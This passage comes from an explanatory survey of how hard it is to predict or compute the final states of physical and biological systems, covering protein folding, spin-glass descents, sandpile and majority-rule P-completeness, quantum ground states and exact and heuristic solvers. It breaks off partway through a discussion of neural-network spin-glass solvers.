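The other chains had lowest-energy shapes too, and the computer found them by going through its list. These chains were difficult only for a process that had to move from shape to shape. However, chains of a single length cannot show how folding time grows with length. Dinner, Sali and Karplus (1996) simulated chains of 125 beads, which folded in a more complicated way. After collapsing, they had to assemble a stable core of about 30 of their 176 native contacts before the rest could fold.

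### Objections to the energy-gap criterion

Bryngelson and colleagues objected to measuring the energy gap only among the most compact shapes, which are a small fraction of all conformations. A chain often has to open up before it can move from one compact shape to another. When all conformations are counted, the gap that matters for folding is between the whole group of native-like states and the lowest-energy state with a very different shape. The gap between the ground state and the state just above it does not matter, because that state is usually a slightly altered version of the native shape.

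Their 27-bead sequences illustrate this. Sequence 002 has a state 6 units above its minimum that shares 26 of the 28 native contacts, so a chain in that state has almost finished folding. Sequence 013 has a state 4 units above its minimum that shares only 9, and a chain trapped there must unfold almost completely to reach the minimum. Bryngelson and colleagues accept that a gap among compact shapes often accompanies the more relevant kind of gap, and interpret the lattice results as support for their own theory.

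In *Factors governing the foldability of proteins* (1996), Klimov and Thirumalai simulated chains of different lengths and found no useful correlation between folding time and the energy gap separating the native state from the next state. Folding time depended instead on the folding temperature Tf and the temperature Tθ at which the chain collapses into a ball. When σ = (Tθ − Tf)/Tθ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, folding took 100,000 to a million times as long. Chains with a small σ collapse and find their native shape at nearly the same temperature, whereas those with a large σ collapse at temperatures well above Tf.

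A chain could also fold quickly without a large gap if the barriers between its misfolded states were unusually low. Plotkin and Wolynes (2003) call such an energy landscape "buffed". The native state must still be somewhat more stable than its competitors, but this margin need not grow in proportion to the chain's length. An earlier simulation by Leopold, Montal and Onuchic also suggested that the routes between states matter. They compared two model sequences, one of which folded quickly to its global minimum while the other failed to do so in several long runs. The first chain's minimum had many connections to other low-energy states, while the second's had few.

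Researchers still dispute which property makes a chain foldable. In all these studies, chains of the same length can differ enormously in how fast they reach their ground state. The number of conformations cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for all chains of a given length.

### Simulating every atom

Lattice models use invented forces. To test whether realistic forces also guide a chain to its native state, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated 12 small proteins and the surrounding water atom by atom in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), using Anton, a supercomputer built for such simulations. The proteins had 10 to 80 amino acids and represented all the main structural types. Each simulation covered 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond. At about 2.5 femtoseconds per step, a millisecond takes about 400 billion steps.

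All 12 proteins folded spontaneously into shapes close to those known from experiments. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues ran the simulations near the temperature at which each protein unfolds, so the chains folded and unfolded more than 400 times in all. Most of the proteins followed one dominant route, forming parts of the native structure in much the same order each time. The parts that formed earlier tended to be those that formed more readily in the unfolded chain. This partly supports Levinthal's idea that local structure guides folding, even though a chain in a funnel does not need a fixed pathway.

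The same force rules worked for all 12 proteins and, unlike the bias in Zwanzig's model, did not include each protein's correct shape. The forces between atoms are therefore enough to create a funnel, at least for these sequences. But the proteins were chosen because they fold unusually fast, and researchers had altered several of them to fold even faster. The results are therefore not evidence about slow proteins, let alone random chains.

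Stefano Piana and colleagues extended the approach in 2013 to ubiquitin, a natural protein of 76 amino acids that takes milliseconds to fold. To reduce the computation such simulations need, Nicholas Charron and colleagues (2025) replaced the atoms with a smaller number of beads and trained a neural network on atomic simulations to calculate the forces between the beads. Their model could fold small proteins unlike those in its training data, and it ran orders of magnitude faster than atomic simulation.

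### How strongly evolution selects for folding

Natural proteins fold well partly because evolution has eliminated sequences that fold poorly. Levinthal thought that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would probably not have a unique fold. He suggested that if a protein's native state is its lowest-energy state, this must be a result of evolution. The strength of this selection depends on how rare foldable sequences are among random ones.

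Theory suggests that they may not be very rare. Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990), in *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, used methods from spin-glass theory to estimate how often a random chain has one dominant fold. They concluded that a significant proportion of all possible sequences could have one. In the random energy model, the probability that the lowest state is at least g below the next one is

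e^(−g/kTg)

With the glass temperature of 241 K from the earlier example, about one random chain in 40 has a gap of at least 3 kT, and about one in 260,000 has a gap of at least 10 kT. The fraction of random chains that can fold thus depends heavily on how large a gap folding requires, but not directly on chain length. In the simulations of Sali and colleagues, at least 15% of random chains folded, although their model gave every pair of beads an independent energy, which is a poor approximation of chains built from 20 amino acids.

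Laboratory results vary just as widely, mainly because experimenters have used different tests. Alan Davidson and Robert Sauer (1994) made random proteins of 80 to 100 amino acids, mostly glutamine, leucine and arginine. Bacteria produced about 5% of them in easily detectable amounts. The three proteins they purified contained helices and resisted digestion by enzymes, and one unfolded abruptly when conditions changed, as natural proteins do. But these proteins dissolved poorly and joined into clusters, so the experiment did not show that random chains often fold into a single, well-defined shape on their own.

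Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak (2001) used a much stricter test, searching about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, for any that bound ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families and estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ can bind ATP. Most sequences that fold would not bind ATP, so foldable sequences are probably much more common.

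There are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible chains of 80 amino acids, so even one in 10¹¹ would leave about 10⁹³ sequences. Many different sequences can also share a shape. Onuchic and colleagues compare versions of the enzyme adenylate kinase from pigs and from single-celled archaea. The two have essentially the same structure, though parts of their sequences are only about 20% identical.

Natural proteins are therefore a selected set of instances, so the fact that they fold is not evidence that all sequences fold easily or that all natural proteins reach their ground states. Selection favours a protein that reaches a working shape and keeps it for long enough. Alpha-lytic protease does this even though its working shape is above its free-energy minimum. Selection also does not remove all frustration. Bryngelson and colleagues expect mutations to leave as much frustration as a protein can tolerate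 while still folding and staying stable.

The proteins that researchers study may also fold better than most. Bryngelson and Wolynes warned that robust proteins that refold readily are the easiest to work with, and that some others may fold only as the cell builds them, one amino acid at a time.

If a protein folds quickly on its own, selection also limits the computation needed to predict its shape. Zou and colleagues estimated an average folding time of 100 milliseconds for *E. coli*. Simulating that takes about 4 × 10¹³ steps, 100 times as many as a millisecond-long simulation on Anton. If the simulated forces are accurate enough, following the chain for that long will show its native state, even if finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard.

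## Proofs about the process instead of the minimum

If matter settles in whatever state it can reach, predicting that state means working out what the process does, and the obvious method is to simulate it. In a lattice where each spin updates in steps according to its nearest neighbours, a spin's state after t steps depends only on the starting states of spins within t bonds of it. In d dimensions, a computer can therefore find that state with a number of updates proportional to t^(d+1). For 100 steps in three dimensions, that is of the order of 100⁴, or 100 million. With one processor per spin, the computer needs only t rounds of updates, the same number as the lattice itself.

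This assumes classical physics and a known starting state. If heat flips spins at random, one simulation gives a typical history, and many simulations give the odds of each outcome.

### A shortcut for a line of sand

Some processes allow a predictor to skip most of the steps. In the sandpile model, each site of a lattice holds a number of grains. A site with at least as many grains as it has neighbours topples, sending one grain to each of them. On a line, two grains are enough to topple a site. Take these ten sites:

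```
0 1 1 1 1 2 1 1 1 0
```

The 2 topples and raises both its neighbours to 2, so they topple in turn. After 20 topplings, the avalanche stops at

```
1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1
```

Moore and Nilsson, in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*, get this result with one sum. Each toppling sends one grain left and one right, so the centre of mass never moves. If the 2 is at position t and the nearest empty sites on either side are at z₁ and z₂, the avalanche fills both and leaves a new empty site at z₁ + z₂ − t, which here is 1 + 10 − 6 = 5.

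A computer can predict how a line of n sites will settle in about n log n steps by handling the 2s one at a time. A line of 1,000 sites with two grains each topples about 84 million times before it settles. Moore and Nilsson also gave a parallel method whose time grows as log³ n. This puts the problem in NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log n.

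### Magnets and sandpiles that work as circuits

Theorists use P-completeness to argue that a process has no such shortcut. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be reduced to it using very little memory. If one P-complete problem had a fast parallel algorithm, every problem in P would have one, and P would equal NC. Most theorists doubt this, because some computations seem to have to be done one step at a time. The standard P-complete problem is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. It remains P-complete even if the circuit contains only AND and OR gates.

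*Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (Moore, 1997) builds such circuits inside a magnet. All spins update together, and each takes the majority direction among itself and its six neighbours on a cubic lattice. A wire is a trough of up spins with down spins along the bottom. Each down spin has three up neighbours, one short of the four it needs to turn up. It turns up one step after the spin before it does, so a signal travels down the wire. Gates are places where three wires meet. The central spin of an OR gate already has three up neighbours, so one incoming signal turns it up. The central spin of an AND gate has only two, so it needs two signals.

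Every bond in this magnet favours aligned spins, so in the ground state all spins point the same way. Predicting a given spin at a given time is still P-complete in three or more dimensions.

Real spins do not all update at the same time, so Moore also considered a magnet at absolute zero in which one randomly chosen spin at a time moves to its lower-energy direction, or takes a random direction if the two energies are equal. Deciding whether a given spin has a nonzero probability of pointing up is also P-complete. However, that probability can be far too small to matter in an experiment, and the proof again relies on carefully arranged starting states.

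Moore and Nilsson proved the corresponding result for sandpiles on a cubic lattice. In their proof, a wire is a path of sites that each hold five grains, one below the threshold. According to the survey *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* (2019), prediction is P-complete for sandpile models in three or more dimensions, including models in which grains travel to more distant sites.

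On a flat lattice, wires cannot pass over each other, and a fast parallel algorithm exists for AND–OR circuits without crossings. Moore therefore conjectured that the flat majority-vote magnet has a shortcut. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson proved that it has none unless P = NC, in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026). Their wires carry a signal for both true and false, but the false signal arrives two steps later. This delay lets two signals cross and keep their values. Each gate is a block of 153 × 153 spins, so a circuit of ten gates needs nearly 3 million spins and takes 6,286 steps to produce its output.

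The proof depends on exact timing, which atoms don't have. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson report an earlier result that deciding whether a given spin can ever change is in NC when spins on a square grid update one at a time in random order. They conjecture that prediction stays P-complete if the spins update one at a time in a known order. The complexity of the ordinary sandpile on a square grid is still open.

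P-completeness is a much weaker obstacle to prediction than NP-hardness. A predictor can still simulate a P-complete process in polynomial time, and faster processors can let the simulation finish before the real system does. Smaller shortcuts are also possible. Moore cites a parallel algorithm for one model of crystal-like growth that reduces the expected time to the original time raised to a power less than one.

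### Descents that take exponentially long

Simulating the process is practical only if it stops soon. When n spins have m bonds of strength 1, the energy lies between −m and m, and each flip that lowers the energy does so by at least 2. The spins can therefore make at most m such flips before they reach a local minimum. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, by Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, proves a more general result for a family of problems that includes maximum cut. The time to reach a local minimum is polynomial in the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of different bond strengths.

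If the couplings can have any strength, the descent can be enormously long. Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, give a simple network in which no spin has more than four bonds. It consists of layers of eight spins on top of a single pair. Flipping the first spin of a layer makes the other seven flip in order, and along the way this sets off the layer below three times. With k layers, the spins make 6 × 3ᵏ − 4 flips before they stop:

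| Layers | Spins | Flips before settling | Strongest bond ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 128 |
| 10 | 84 | 354,290 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 164 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 50 | 404 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁴⁶ |

At every moment only one flip lowers the energy, so the spins have no quicker route. At 2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds per flip, the attempt time in copper-manganese alloys, the last network would take about 27,000 years to settle. No material has bonds whose strengths differ by a factor of 10⁴⁶, and at any realistic temperature heat would overwhelm the weak bonds.

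A predictor that tries to find the end of such a descent without following it faces a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Simulating n spins fits this description because it stores only n bits, though it may run for up to 2ⁿ steps. PSPACE contains all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is one to which every problem in PSPACE reduces. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) explains that finding a local minimum the spins can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete when the couplings are part of the input.

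### Finding any local minimum

A predictor might settle for an easier task, to find any local minimum at all. In 1988, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) for such tasks. A problem belongs to PLS if fast algorithms can do three things:

1. produce some starting configuration
2. calculate the energy of any configuration
3. find a neighbouring configuration with lower energy, or report that there is none.

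Every step of the search is then fast, but the number of steps may be exponential. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a local minimum of a spin network is PLS-complete, even if every bond is opposing and there is no field. A method that quickly found a local minimum for every choice of couplings could therefore be used to find local optima quickly for every problem in PLS. Nobody knows of such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

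PLS-complete problems are probably easier than NP-hard ones. Yannakakis notes that no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which would mean that "no" answers to NP problems always have short certificates too. A local minimum always exists and is easy to recognise, whereas nobody knows an easy way to check that a configuration is the ground state.

The difficulty also depends on the number of bonds per spin. According to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026), every descent is short if no spin has more than three bonds. With four, descents can be exponentially long, but whether finding a local minimum is PLS-complete is still open. With five, it is PLS-complete. These results allow any pattern of bonds. On a flat lattice without a field, the matching method finds a ground state, which is also a local minimum, so finding a local minimum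 is easy there even if the spins themselves would descend slowly.

### What a little noise does

Michel and Scott's network works only if its couplings are extremely precise. Suppose we scale the 20-layer version so that its strongest bond is 1, then add a random error of about one part in a million to every bond. In about 13 of the layers, the errors are larger than every designed coupling.

Smoothed analysis makes this into a theorem. An adversary chooses the network and the approximate couplings, and chance then perturbs each coupling a little. The parameter φ is the highest probability density of any coupling, so errors spread evenly over a range of 0.01 give φ = 100. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved that with high probability every descent, from every starting state and with the flips in any order, takes at most

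φ n^(O(√log n))

flips. This grows slightly faster than a polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

The proof starts from the fact that the total energy can fall by at most about n² if no coupling is stronger than 1. A very long descent must therefore consist mostly of flips that each lower the energy by less than a tiny amount ε. The chance that a given flip has such a small effect is at most φε. If k flips were independent, the chance that all of them had such small effects would be at most (φε)ᵏ, which quickly becomes negligible as k grows. Flips that share couplings are not independent, so most of the proof consists of showing that any long sequence contains enough flips that behave as if they were.

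For some networks the bound is truly polynomial. Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016) proved this for networks in which every pair of spins has a noisy coupling. Robert Elsässer and Tobias Tscheuschner proved it for networks in which the number of bonds per spin is at most proportional to log n, which include every lattice. Their paper, *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010), also contains the PLS-completeness proof for five bonds per spin. Schwartzman's *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* extended the polynomial bound to a wider range of sparse networks.

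Noise in the couplings does not always guarantee a short descent. Michel and Scott constructed networks with completely random couplings in which a descent can take at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, if up to three spins may flip at once. Some moves in these descents flip three spins when flipping just one of them would have lowered the energy more, so a real system would be unlikely to follow such a descent.

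The smoothed bounds therefore suggest that a real disordered magnet, cooled suddenly, should soon reach a local minimum. This is compatible with decades of ageing in spin glasses, because the theorems cover only moves that lower the energy, while ageing involves heat lifting the magnet out of one minimum and into another.

### Routes between two shapes of an RNA molecule

A folding molecule also has to cross energy barriers, and the lowest barrier between two shapes can be hard to compute even when both shapes are known. Suppose an RNA molecule has the pairs 2–5, 6–9 and 10–12 and has to change to 1–3, 4–7 and 8–11. We number only the bases that pair at some stage. Each pair lowers the energy by 1, and no two pairs may cross. Every new pair crosses one or two old ones, which must break first.

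If the changes go from left to right, the molecule breaks 2–5, forms 1–3, breaks 6–9, forms 4–7, breaks 10–12 and forms 8–11. Its energy never rises more than 1 above the starting level. If it forms 8–11 first, it must break both 6–9 and 10–12 beforehand, so the barrier is 2. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier, so whether the change happens at all can depend on the order.

In 2009, Ján Maňuch, Chris Thachuk and colleagues proved that deciding whether some order of breaking and forming base pairs keeps the energy barrier below a given height is NP-complete. A simple formula finds the minimum-energy structure when pairs cannot cross, so here the route is harder to compute than the minimum. Their model counts pairs instead of using measured energies. It also considers only direct routes, on which the molecule forms no temporary pairs, although a real molecule might lower its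 barrier by forming some.

The molecule follows whichever routes heat makes likely, so the hardness of the barrier problem does not imply that it finds the best route. A predictor can simulate the likely routes for as long as the real change takes.

### Folding during synthesis

Cells build RNA one base at a time, and the finished part starts folding before the rest exists. In the Oritatami model of this process, the chain is a string of beads on a triangular grid. Only the newest few beads can move, and they take the positions that give them the most bonds. Each time the chain grows by a bead, the oldest of the moving beads freezes in place.

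*Proving the Turing Universality of Oritatami Co-Transcriptional Folding* (2015) shows that such a chain can carry out any computation as it folds. The beads already in place store the data, and new stretches of chain fold differently depending on what they touch. This means no algorithm can tell, for every such chain, whether it will ever form a given pattern, because that algorithm could also be used to tell whether any computer program ever stops.

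However, predicting the shape after a given number of beads is easy. If three beads can move at a time, they have at most 6³ = 216 arrangements, so a simulation needs a fixed amount of work per bead. The NP-hardness proofs for lattice proteins do not apply to this chain, because folding it does not require finding the best overall fold.

The model leaves out heat, which would sometimes put a bead in the wrong place or release a frozen one. The construction also uses hundreds of kinds of bead, while RNA has only four bases. An unlimited computation needs a chain of unlimited length.

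### Which mixtures a set of reactions can produce

A chemical reaction network is a list of reactions together with the number of molecules of each kind. The reachability problem asks whether some sequence of reactions turns one given mixture into another. It can be extremely hard, because a short list of reactions can produce huge numbers of molecules. Consider these four:

- C₁ + X → C₁ + 2Y
- C₁ → D₁
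- D₁ + Y → D₁ + X
- D₁ → C₂

One molecule of C₁ can turn every X into two Ys. It then changes into D₁, which turns the Ys back into Xs, so the amount of X doubles. C₂ can start another round with its own four reactions. With 50 rounds, 200 reactions can turn one molecule of X into 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

More elaborate networks can count to much larger numbers. In 2021, two groups independently proved that deciding reachability in general takes time that grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. If every reaction preserves the total number of molecules, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

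Reachability counts a mixture as possible however unlikely it is. To get the full 2⁵⁰ molecules, each C and D must convert every molecule before changing itself, and in a real flask most would change too early. The 200 reactions also create matter from nothing, which represents an unlimited supply of raw materials. A chemist usually wants to know the likely mixture after an hour, and can estimate that by simulating random collisions. But networks with random collisions can still be complex. David Soloveichik and colleagues showed in 2008 that a well-mixed solution with such collisions can carry out any computation with as small a chance of error as one likes, given enough molecules and time.

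### Evolution on rugged landscapes

Artem Kaznatcheev applied the theory of local search to evolution in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). In his model, a genotype is a list of n genes, and a population moves by single mutations that increase its fitness. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve, so it corresponds to a local minimum of energy.

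Kaznatcheev argued that an evolving population may not reach any fitness peak, even a local one, in a reasonable time. Biologists usually explain a failure to reach the highest peak by saying that the population is stuck on a lower one. Finding a peak is PLS-complete when each gene's effect depends on two or more others. Unless every PLS problem can be solved in polynomial time, no evolutionary mechanism can reach a peak in polynomial time on every such landscape, whatever its mutation rate or population structure.

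A computer can quickly find the highest peak on some of these landscapes. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) reports that Kaznatcheev and Volgering built landscapes on which every uphill path from a given start is exponentially long, although the interactions between genes form a narrow strip. The layer method for lattices is fast on such a strip, but a population restricted to single uphill steps cannot use it.

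Kaznatcheev connected the argument to an experiment in which *E. coli* were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. A hard landscape would produce this result, but so would an easy one on which useful mutations are rare.

The proofs use constructed landscapes and assume that the environment never changes and that selection acts on fitness differences however small. In real populations, chance outweighs very small differences. Noise in the landscape may also shorten the climb. The bound of Chen, Guo and colleagues applies to any sum of pairwise interactions with noisy weights, but not to the landscape in Kaznatcheev's proof, where three genes interact at once.

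### Ground states of quantum matter

So far every spin has had a definite direction. Electrons and atomic spins are quantum systems, and describing the joint state of n quantum spins generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. No known classical algorithm can simulate every quantum process without an exponential slowdown. A quantum computer can do so with only a polynomial slowdown, so the rule that computers can simulate natural processes efficiently is known to hold here only for quantum computers.

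Quantum ground states are also harder to find. Quantum spins can be frustrated even when their bonds don't form a loop. In the Heisenberg model, a magnet whose bonds involve all three components of each spin, an opposing bond between two spins can lower the energy to −3. Three spins in a row have two such bonds, but their lowest energy is −4 instead of −6, because the state that fully satisfies one bond links its two spins too closely for either to fully satisfy a bond with the third.

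The general task is the local Hamiltonian problem. We are given an energy function whose terms each involve only a few spins, and two numbers a < b that differ by at least 1/poly(n). We are promised that the lowest energy is either at most a or at least b, and we must decide which. This problem is complete for QMA, the quantum version of NP, in which the certificate is a quantum state and a quantum computer checks it. QMA-completeness is good evidence that even a quantum computer cannot solve every instance efficiently.

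Cubitt and Montanaro, in *Complexity classification of local Hamiltonian problems*, classified every set of interactions between pairs of two-level spins:

| Allowed interactions | Finding the lowest energy |
|---|---|
| Only fields on single spins | In P |
| All become classical after one rotation of the axes | NP-complete |
| Classical bonds after such a rotation, plus fields in other directions | Equivalent to the Ising model in a sideways field, probably easier than QMA-complete |
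| Anything else, including the Heisenberg model | QMA-complete |

Cubitt and Montanaro allow bonds of either sign between spins at any distance, with strengths that can grow with the system's size, and acknowledge that this makes some instances less physical. The Heisenberg model on a square grid with equal bonds is still QMA-complete if each spin can have its own magnetic field.

Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete extended the hardness results to electrons in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007). They studied the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between lattice sites and repel each other when they share one, and proved that estimating its ground-state energy is QMA-complete if the magnetic field can vary from site to site.

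Their result also limits density functional theory, one of the main methods of computational chemistry, which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. As *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) explains, the method relies on a universal functional, which gives the lowest combined kinetic and repulsion energy consistent with a given density. The functional is the same for all molecules, and only the attraction of the nuclei differs. Anyone who could compute it efficiently could search over densities to find the ground-state energy of any molecule, and of the hard instances too. So no efficient method can compute the functional accurately for every density unless all QMA problems can be solved efficiently.

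Chemists use approximate functionals instead. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) showed that the problem can remain NP-complete in the worst case even with an approximation that treats the electrons as independent. As with spin glasses, the hard instances are artificially constructed, here with fields that no ordinary molecule produces.

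### Cooling a quantum system

If a quantum system cannot always reach its ground state, cooling should leave it in a local minimum. In *Local minima in quantum systems*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) count a state as a local minimum if contact with a cold environment cannot lower its energy by more than a small set amount. This definition ignores smaller improvements, which rules out exponentially long descents like those in Michel and Scott's network. They prove that a quantum computer can always find such a state efficiently by imitating the cooling.

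A classical computer probably can't efficiently predict where some quantum systems settle when cooled, even if it only has to report one measurable property of a single spin. The proof uses a family of two-dimensional systems whose ground states encode the results of quantum computations. Chen, Huang and colleagues showed that these systems have no local minima other than their ground states, so cooling always leads to the encoded answer. An efficient classical algorithm for predicting where they settle could therefore reproduce every quantum computation efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible.

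These systems are specially designed, and the cooling is idealised, with the environment acting weakly on the system. But unlike spin glasses in the usual picture, they reach their lowest energy quickly, and the only difficulty is predicting the result with a classical computer.

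## How well solvers and trained models do in practice

NP-hardness describes the worst case, but users usually need answers only for particular instances. Lance Fortnow wrote in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. Some of these tools also prove that their answer is optimal, while others usually find the ground state much faster but give no proof.

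### Proving that no configuration has lower energy

The energy of any spin configuration is an upper limit on the ground-state energy. Proving that a configuration is a ground state also requires a lower limit, an energy that no configuration can go below. If the configuration's energy equals the lower limit, it is a ground state.

Caracciolo, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Simulated annealing, optimization, searching for ground states*, call branch-and-cut the most powerful exact method for hard spin glasses. It assigns each bond a number x, which is 1 if the two spins differ and 0 if they agree. Without a field, the energy is then

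E = −Σ J + 2 Σ J x

This is easy to minimise if each x can take any value from 0 to 1. But most choices of x don't correspond to any configuration. If we follow a loop of bonds back to its start, the spin must return to its original value, so an even number of bonds in the loop have x = 1. Branch-and-cut expresses this as a set of inequalities for each loop.

For the frustrated triangle, E = 3 − 2(x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₁₃). Without the loop rule, E is lowest when all three x equal 1, which gives a lower bound of −3. The loop rule x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₁₃ ≤ 2 raises the bound to −1. Six configurations reach this bound, so they are ground states.

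A large network has exponentially many loops, so the solver starts with a few rules and adds others only when its current solution breaks them. Rehfeldt, Koch and Shinano find broken rules by joining two copies of the network (*Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems*, 2022). Each bond has length x within a copy and length 1 − x between the copies. A path shorter than 1 from a spin to its twin in the other copy corresponds to a loop whose rule is broken. In the triangle with every x equal to 1, such a path has length 0.

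The loop rules are not always enough to find the minimum. If five spins all oppose one another, setting every x to 2/3 satisfies every loop rule and gives a lower limit of −3.33, but the true minimum is −2. When a gap like this remains, the solver usually has to branch, which means picking a bond with a fractional x and solving the problem twice, once with x = 0 and once with x = 1. It drops any branch whose lower limit is no better than the best configuration found so far. The number of branches can grow exponentially.

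Rehfeldt and colleagues tested their solver on cubic lattices whose opposite faces are joined:

| Lattice | Couplings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 × 8 | Normal distribution | Proved optimal in 8.5 seconds on one thread |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | ±1 | Proved optimal in 24 minutes on eight threads |
| 15 × 15 × 15 | Normal distribution | Proved optimal within 3 days on 80 threads |
| 15 × 15 × 15 | ±1 | Not proved after 3 days, with a gap of 1.8% |

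For the largest lattice, the layer method would need a table with 2²²⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶⁷) entries. The ±1 lattices are probably harder because many configurations have nearly the same energy, which makes it difficult to drop branches.

The 15 × 15 × 15 result is for a single sample. Caracciolo and colleagues report that the largest three-dimensional lattices solved exactly have 12³ spins, which was the limit for studies of many samples. In the 1990s that limit was about 8³, according to *Ground-state behavior of the 3d +/-J random-bond Ising model*. Networks in which most spins interact are much harder, and Rehfeldt and colleagues put the limit for the best exact methods at roughly 300 spins.

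Solvers can handle far larger lattices in two dimensions. Caracciolo and colleagues cite matching calculations on grids of 10,000 × 10,000 spins. Matching doesn't directly handle a grid whose opposite edges are joined in both directions, but branch-and-cut does. *The critical exponents of the two-dimensional Ising spin glass revisited* reports average times of 160 seconds for 40 × 40 grids and 1,500 seconds for 60 × 60 grids on 1990s computers. Branch-and-cut also works with a magnetic field, one of Barahona's hard cases. In *Exact Ground States of Ising Spin Glasses*, De Simone, Diehl and colleagues found that strong fields made the problem easier, but that running times for large grids varied too much from sample to sample for routine use.

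### Proving that an HP fold is the best

It is easy to count the contacts in a fold of the HP model. But as OPIG's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* explains, it is hard to check that no other fold has lower energy. Rolf Backofen and Sebastian Will developed a program that can prove this for many chains in three dimensions. It works as follows:

1. List the possible shapes of the core, the set of lattice points that the H beads occupy, starting with those that have the most pairs of neighbouring points.
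2. Try to thread the chain through the first core, with every H bead inside, every P bead outside and no two beads on the same point.
3. If the chain doesn't fit, try the next core.

The number of contacts is the number of neighbouring pairs in the core minus the number of H–H links along the chain. The sequence fixes the number of links, so the first core that the chain fits gives the best possible fold.

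The twelve-bead chain PHPPHPPHPPHP has four H beads. On a flat grid, four points can have at most four neighbouring pairs, and only a square has that many. The fold shown earlier puts the four H beads at the corners of a square, so no fold can be better. In the chain HPHPHPH, all four H beads are at odd positions, so none can touch. The program would have to reject every core with a neighbouring pair before proving that the best fold has no contacts.

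The threading step uses constraint programming. For each bead, the program keeps a list of points that the bead could still occupy. Placing one bead removes points from the other lists, and if a list becomes empty, the program goes back and tries another placement.

The list of cores depends only on the number of H beads, so the program can reuse it for any chain with the same number. Backofen and Will's method has found provably best folds for chains of 200 beads on a lattice where each point has 12 neighbours, often within seconds once the cores are available. Sequences that don't fit any of the most compact cores can take much longer. Berger and Leighton's hardness proof concerns the threading step, because the best core in their problem is a cube.

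### Searching without a proof

A heuristic is a search method that doesn't guarantee the best answer. De Simone and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show how far its answer is from the minimum. For the 15 × 15 × 15 lattice that Rehfeldt and colleagues solved, the best previously reported cut was 1.4% below the maximum, but nobody could have known this without an exact bound.

The simplest physical heuristic is simulated annealing, which flips spins at random while slowly lowering the temperature. Like a real magnet, it can get stuck behind energy barriers. Parallel tempering reduces this problem by simulating copies of the same sample at several temperatures. From time to time, it proposes that two copies swap configurations. If their temperatures are T₁ and T₂ and their energies E₁ and E₂, it accepts the swap with probability

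min(1, e^((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(E₁ − E₂)))

in units where k = 1. Suppose the copy at temperature 0.5 has energy −100 and the copy at temperature 1 has energy −102. The exponent is 2, so they always swap, and the lower-energy configuration moves to the colder temperature. If the energies were the other way round, they would swap only 14% of the time. A configuration that is stuck at a low temperature can thus move to a higher one, cross a barrier there and return.

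*Cluster moves with an entropic reservoir accelerate low-temperature simulations* (Chilin, Marinari and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to flip many spins at once. The method takes two copies at the same temperature and divides the lattice into connected regions where the copies agree and regions where they disagree. It then flips every spin in randomly chosen regions, in both copies. This leaves the combined energy unchanged. A bond inside a region is unaffected because both its spins flip or neither does. A bond between two regions contributes opposite energies in the two copies, so its total is zero before and after the flip.

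With this method, Chilin and colleagues brought lattices of 16³ spins to equilibrium at about a fifth of the glass temperature. They had a budget of 2.5 million processor hours for about 2,000 samples. Samples with strong temperature chaos, which also affects real magnets during cooling, were especially slow to reach equilibrium.

Finding ground states is easier in practice than sampling at a low temperature, but it is still limited to systems of modest size. Chilin and colleagues consider 14³ spins the record for finding ground states in large numbers of samples. That record came from a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good configurations to make new ones.

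### Neural networks for spin glasses

In 2023, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for spin glass ground states through deep reinforcement learning*, reported that a neural network trained by trial and error improved on simulated annealing and parallel tempering. The physicist Stefan Boettcher disagreed. Earlier calculations had shown that the average ground-state energy per spin of a cubic lattice of side L is approximately

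−1.701 + 1.641/L^2.76

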